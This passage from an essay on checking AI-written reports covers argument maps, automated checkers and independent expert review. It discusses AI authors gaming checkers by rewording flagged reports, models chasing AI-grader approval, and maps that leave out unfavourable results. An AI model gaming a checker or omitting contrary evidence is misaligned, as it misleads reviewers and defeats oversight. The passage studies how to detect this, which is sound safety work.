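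An expert can also accept a report's conclusion but find its argument inadequate. Suppose a company argues that the risk from its model is low, both because the model isn't capable enough to cause a catastrophe and because the company's monitoring would stop it. An expert might think the model's limited capability is enough to show that the risk is low, but find the case for the monitoring weak.

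An argument map would show the two grounds as separate branches under the same conclusion, with most of the support coming from one of them. That branch will weaken as models become more capable. A reader who knew only that the expert had agreed might expect the conclusion to hold for the next model too.

Some of the evidence may not be public. METR reviewed the Opus 4.6 report using an unredacted version and other materials from Anthropic. Someone with only the public version could map every step of the argument correctly and still be unable to assess what Anthropic had redacted.

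There is little evidence on whether language models can find the gaps in a safety case. When several models reviewed safety arguments in 2025, their assessments of how well each argument dealt with criticism differed. A more direct test would remove one doubt and its answer from a good safety case and check whether a model's review raises that doubt. This would probably be difficult for models, since they are bad at detecting missing material. The neat layout of a safety case diagram may make it harder, because each remaining box would still have something beneath it.

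### Asking the author for a map

An organisation could require an AI system to submit an argument map with every report. The main advantage is that nobody would have to extract the map from the text. The software that Bhargava and colleagues tested missed most of the links in conversations and debates, and links between distant chapters of a report are likely to be just as hard to recover. The system that wrote the report can state, for example, that the recommendation on page 38 rests on a finding on page 15, and producing the map takes very little compute.

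The map also gives a critic specific statements to dispute. If the AI writing the report about M has to explain why 500 tests are enough, it must either defend a premise about those tests or leave a visible gap. A map could also save reading time, as graphs of an AI system's reasoning did for students.

On the other hand, an author's map may be better argued than the report. A model can always connect its evidence to its conclusion with a catch-all premise like E in the testing memo, and GPT-5 sometimes even added the conclusion as a premise. Such a map would look complete and pass a test of validity.

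The author also chooses what to leave out of the map. If it omits an unfavourable result from chapter 4, the argument looks stronger than it would on a careful reading, and a reviewer who starts from the map may not think to look for that result. ScientistCrew's auditor similarly missed an overstatement because it relied on its ledger of claims.

Another objection is that a model may write the map after the report, so the map might not describe how the model reached its conclusions. This matters for judging whether the model is honest, but less for judging whether its conclusions are supported. A conclusion can have good support even if the author thought of the reasons afterwards, as lawyers and scientists often do.

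No published trial seems to have compared reviewers who had the author's argument map with reviewers who had only the report. A map still seems worth requesting if each box quotes the report with a page number and any added premises are marked. A simple program can then check the quotations against the report. The reviewer should map the main recommendation before opening the author's map, then reread the passages where the two differ. Asking the author to list the strongest evidence against each recommendation would also help, although a model that has misunderstood the subject will probably leave out the evidence that matters most.

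### Training against the checker

Authors who know that a checker will examine their reports have a reason to satisfy it. An AI author can learn to do so in training, if a developer rewards it for reports that pass, or can do so within a single job by revising its draft until the checker flags no more problems.

Suppose a model writes 100 reports, 40 of which have an unsupported main conclusion. A checker flags 28 of those 40 and wrongly flags 6 of the 60 sound reports. If the organisation discards every flagged report, 66 remain and 12 of them are unsupported, or 18% instead of 40%. If the model instead rewrites the flagged reports until they pass, but changes only the wording, all 100 reports pass and 40 are still unsupported. If the rewriting fixes half of the 28 unsupported reports, by adding evidence or narrowing the conclusion, 26 of the 100 passing reports are still unsupported.

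Recent models seem to be good at pleasing AI graders. In *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (2026), the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz complains that GPT-6.2 Astra "seems very good at going after what an AI grader will regard highly", even when the user wants something else. This is one user's impression, but Liao and colleagues measured something similar in the earlier GPT-6 Astra, whose needless hedging earned higher scores from AI reviewers.

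Conceptual work may be especially vulnerable to models that learn to please a checker. Faulty code that pleases a checker will still fail when somebody runs it, but a strategy report has no comparable test, and the checker's approval may be the only feedback anyone gets for years. The stylistic differences in LMCA suggest how this could go wrong. A model trained to write objections that score well might learn to imitate the researchers' long, careful style before it learns to find better objections.

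However, training on argument analysis can teach a real skill, as it seems to have done for Ryu and colleagues' small models. Cooper and colleagues built their tests partly because they hope better conceptual reasoning will help AI systems reduce risks from AI. Developers are unlikely to improve a skill they can't measure, so refusing to train on any such measure would have a downside too.

The danger depends largely on whether anyone keeps an independent check. Experts can provide one by reviewing a random sample of reports that passed, as long as their verdicts are kept out of the model's training. A second model judge is not independent enough, because judges tend to make the same mistakes and a report written to pass one may pass the other. In the example where rewriting changes only the wording, experts who could recognise the fault would find it in about 12 of 30 reports that passed.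 If a growing share of reports passes the checker but the experts' results stay the same, the model is probably learning to pass the checker without arguing any better.
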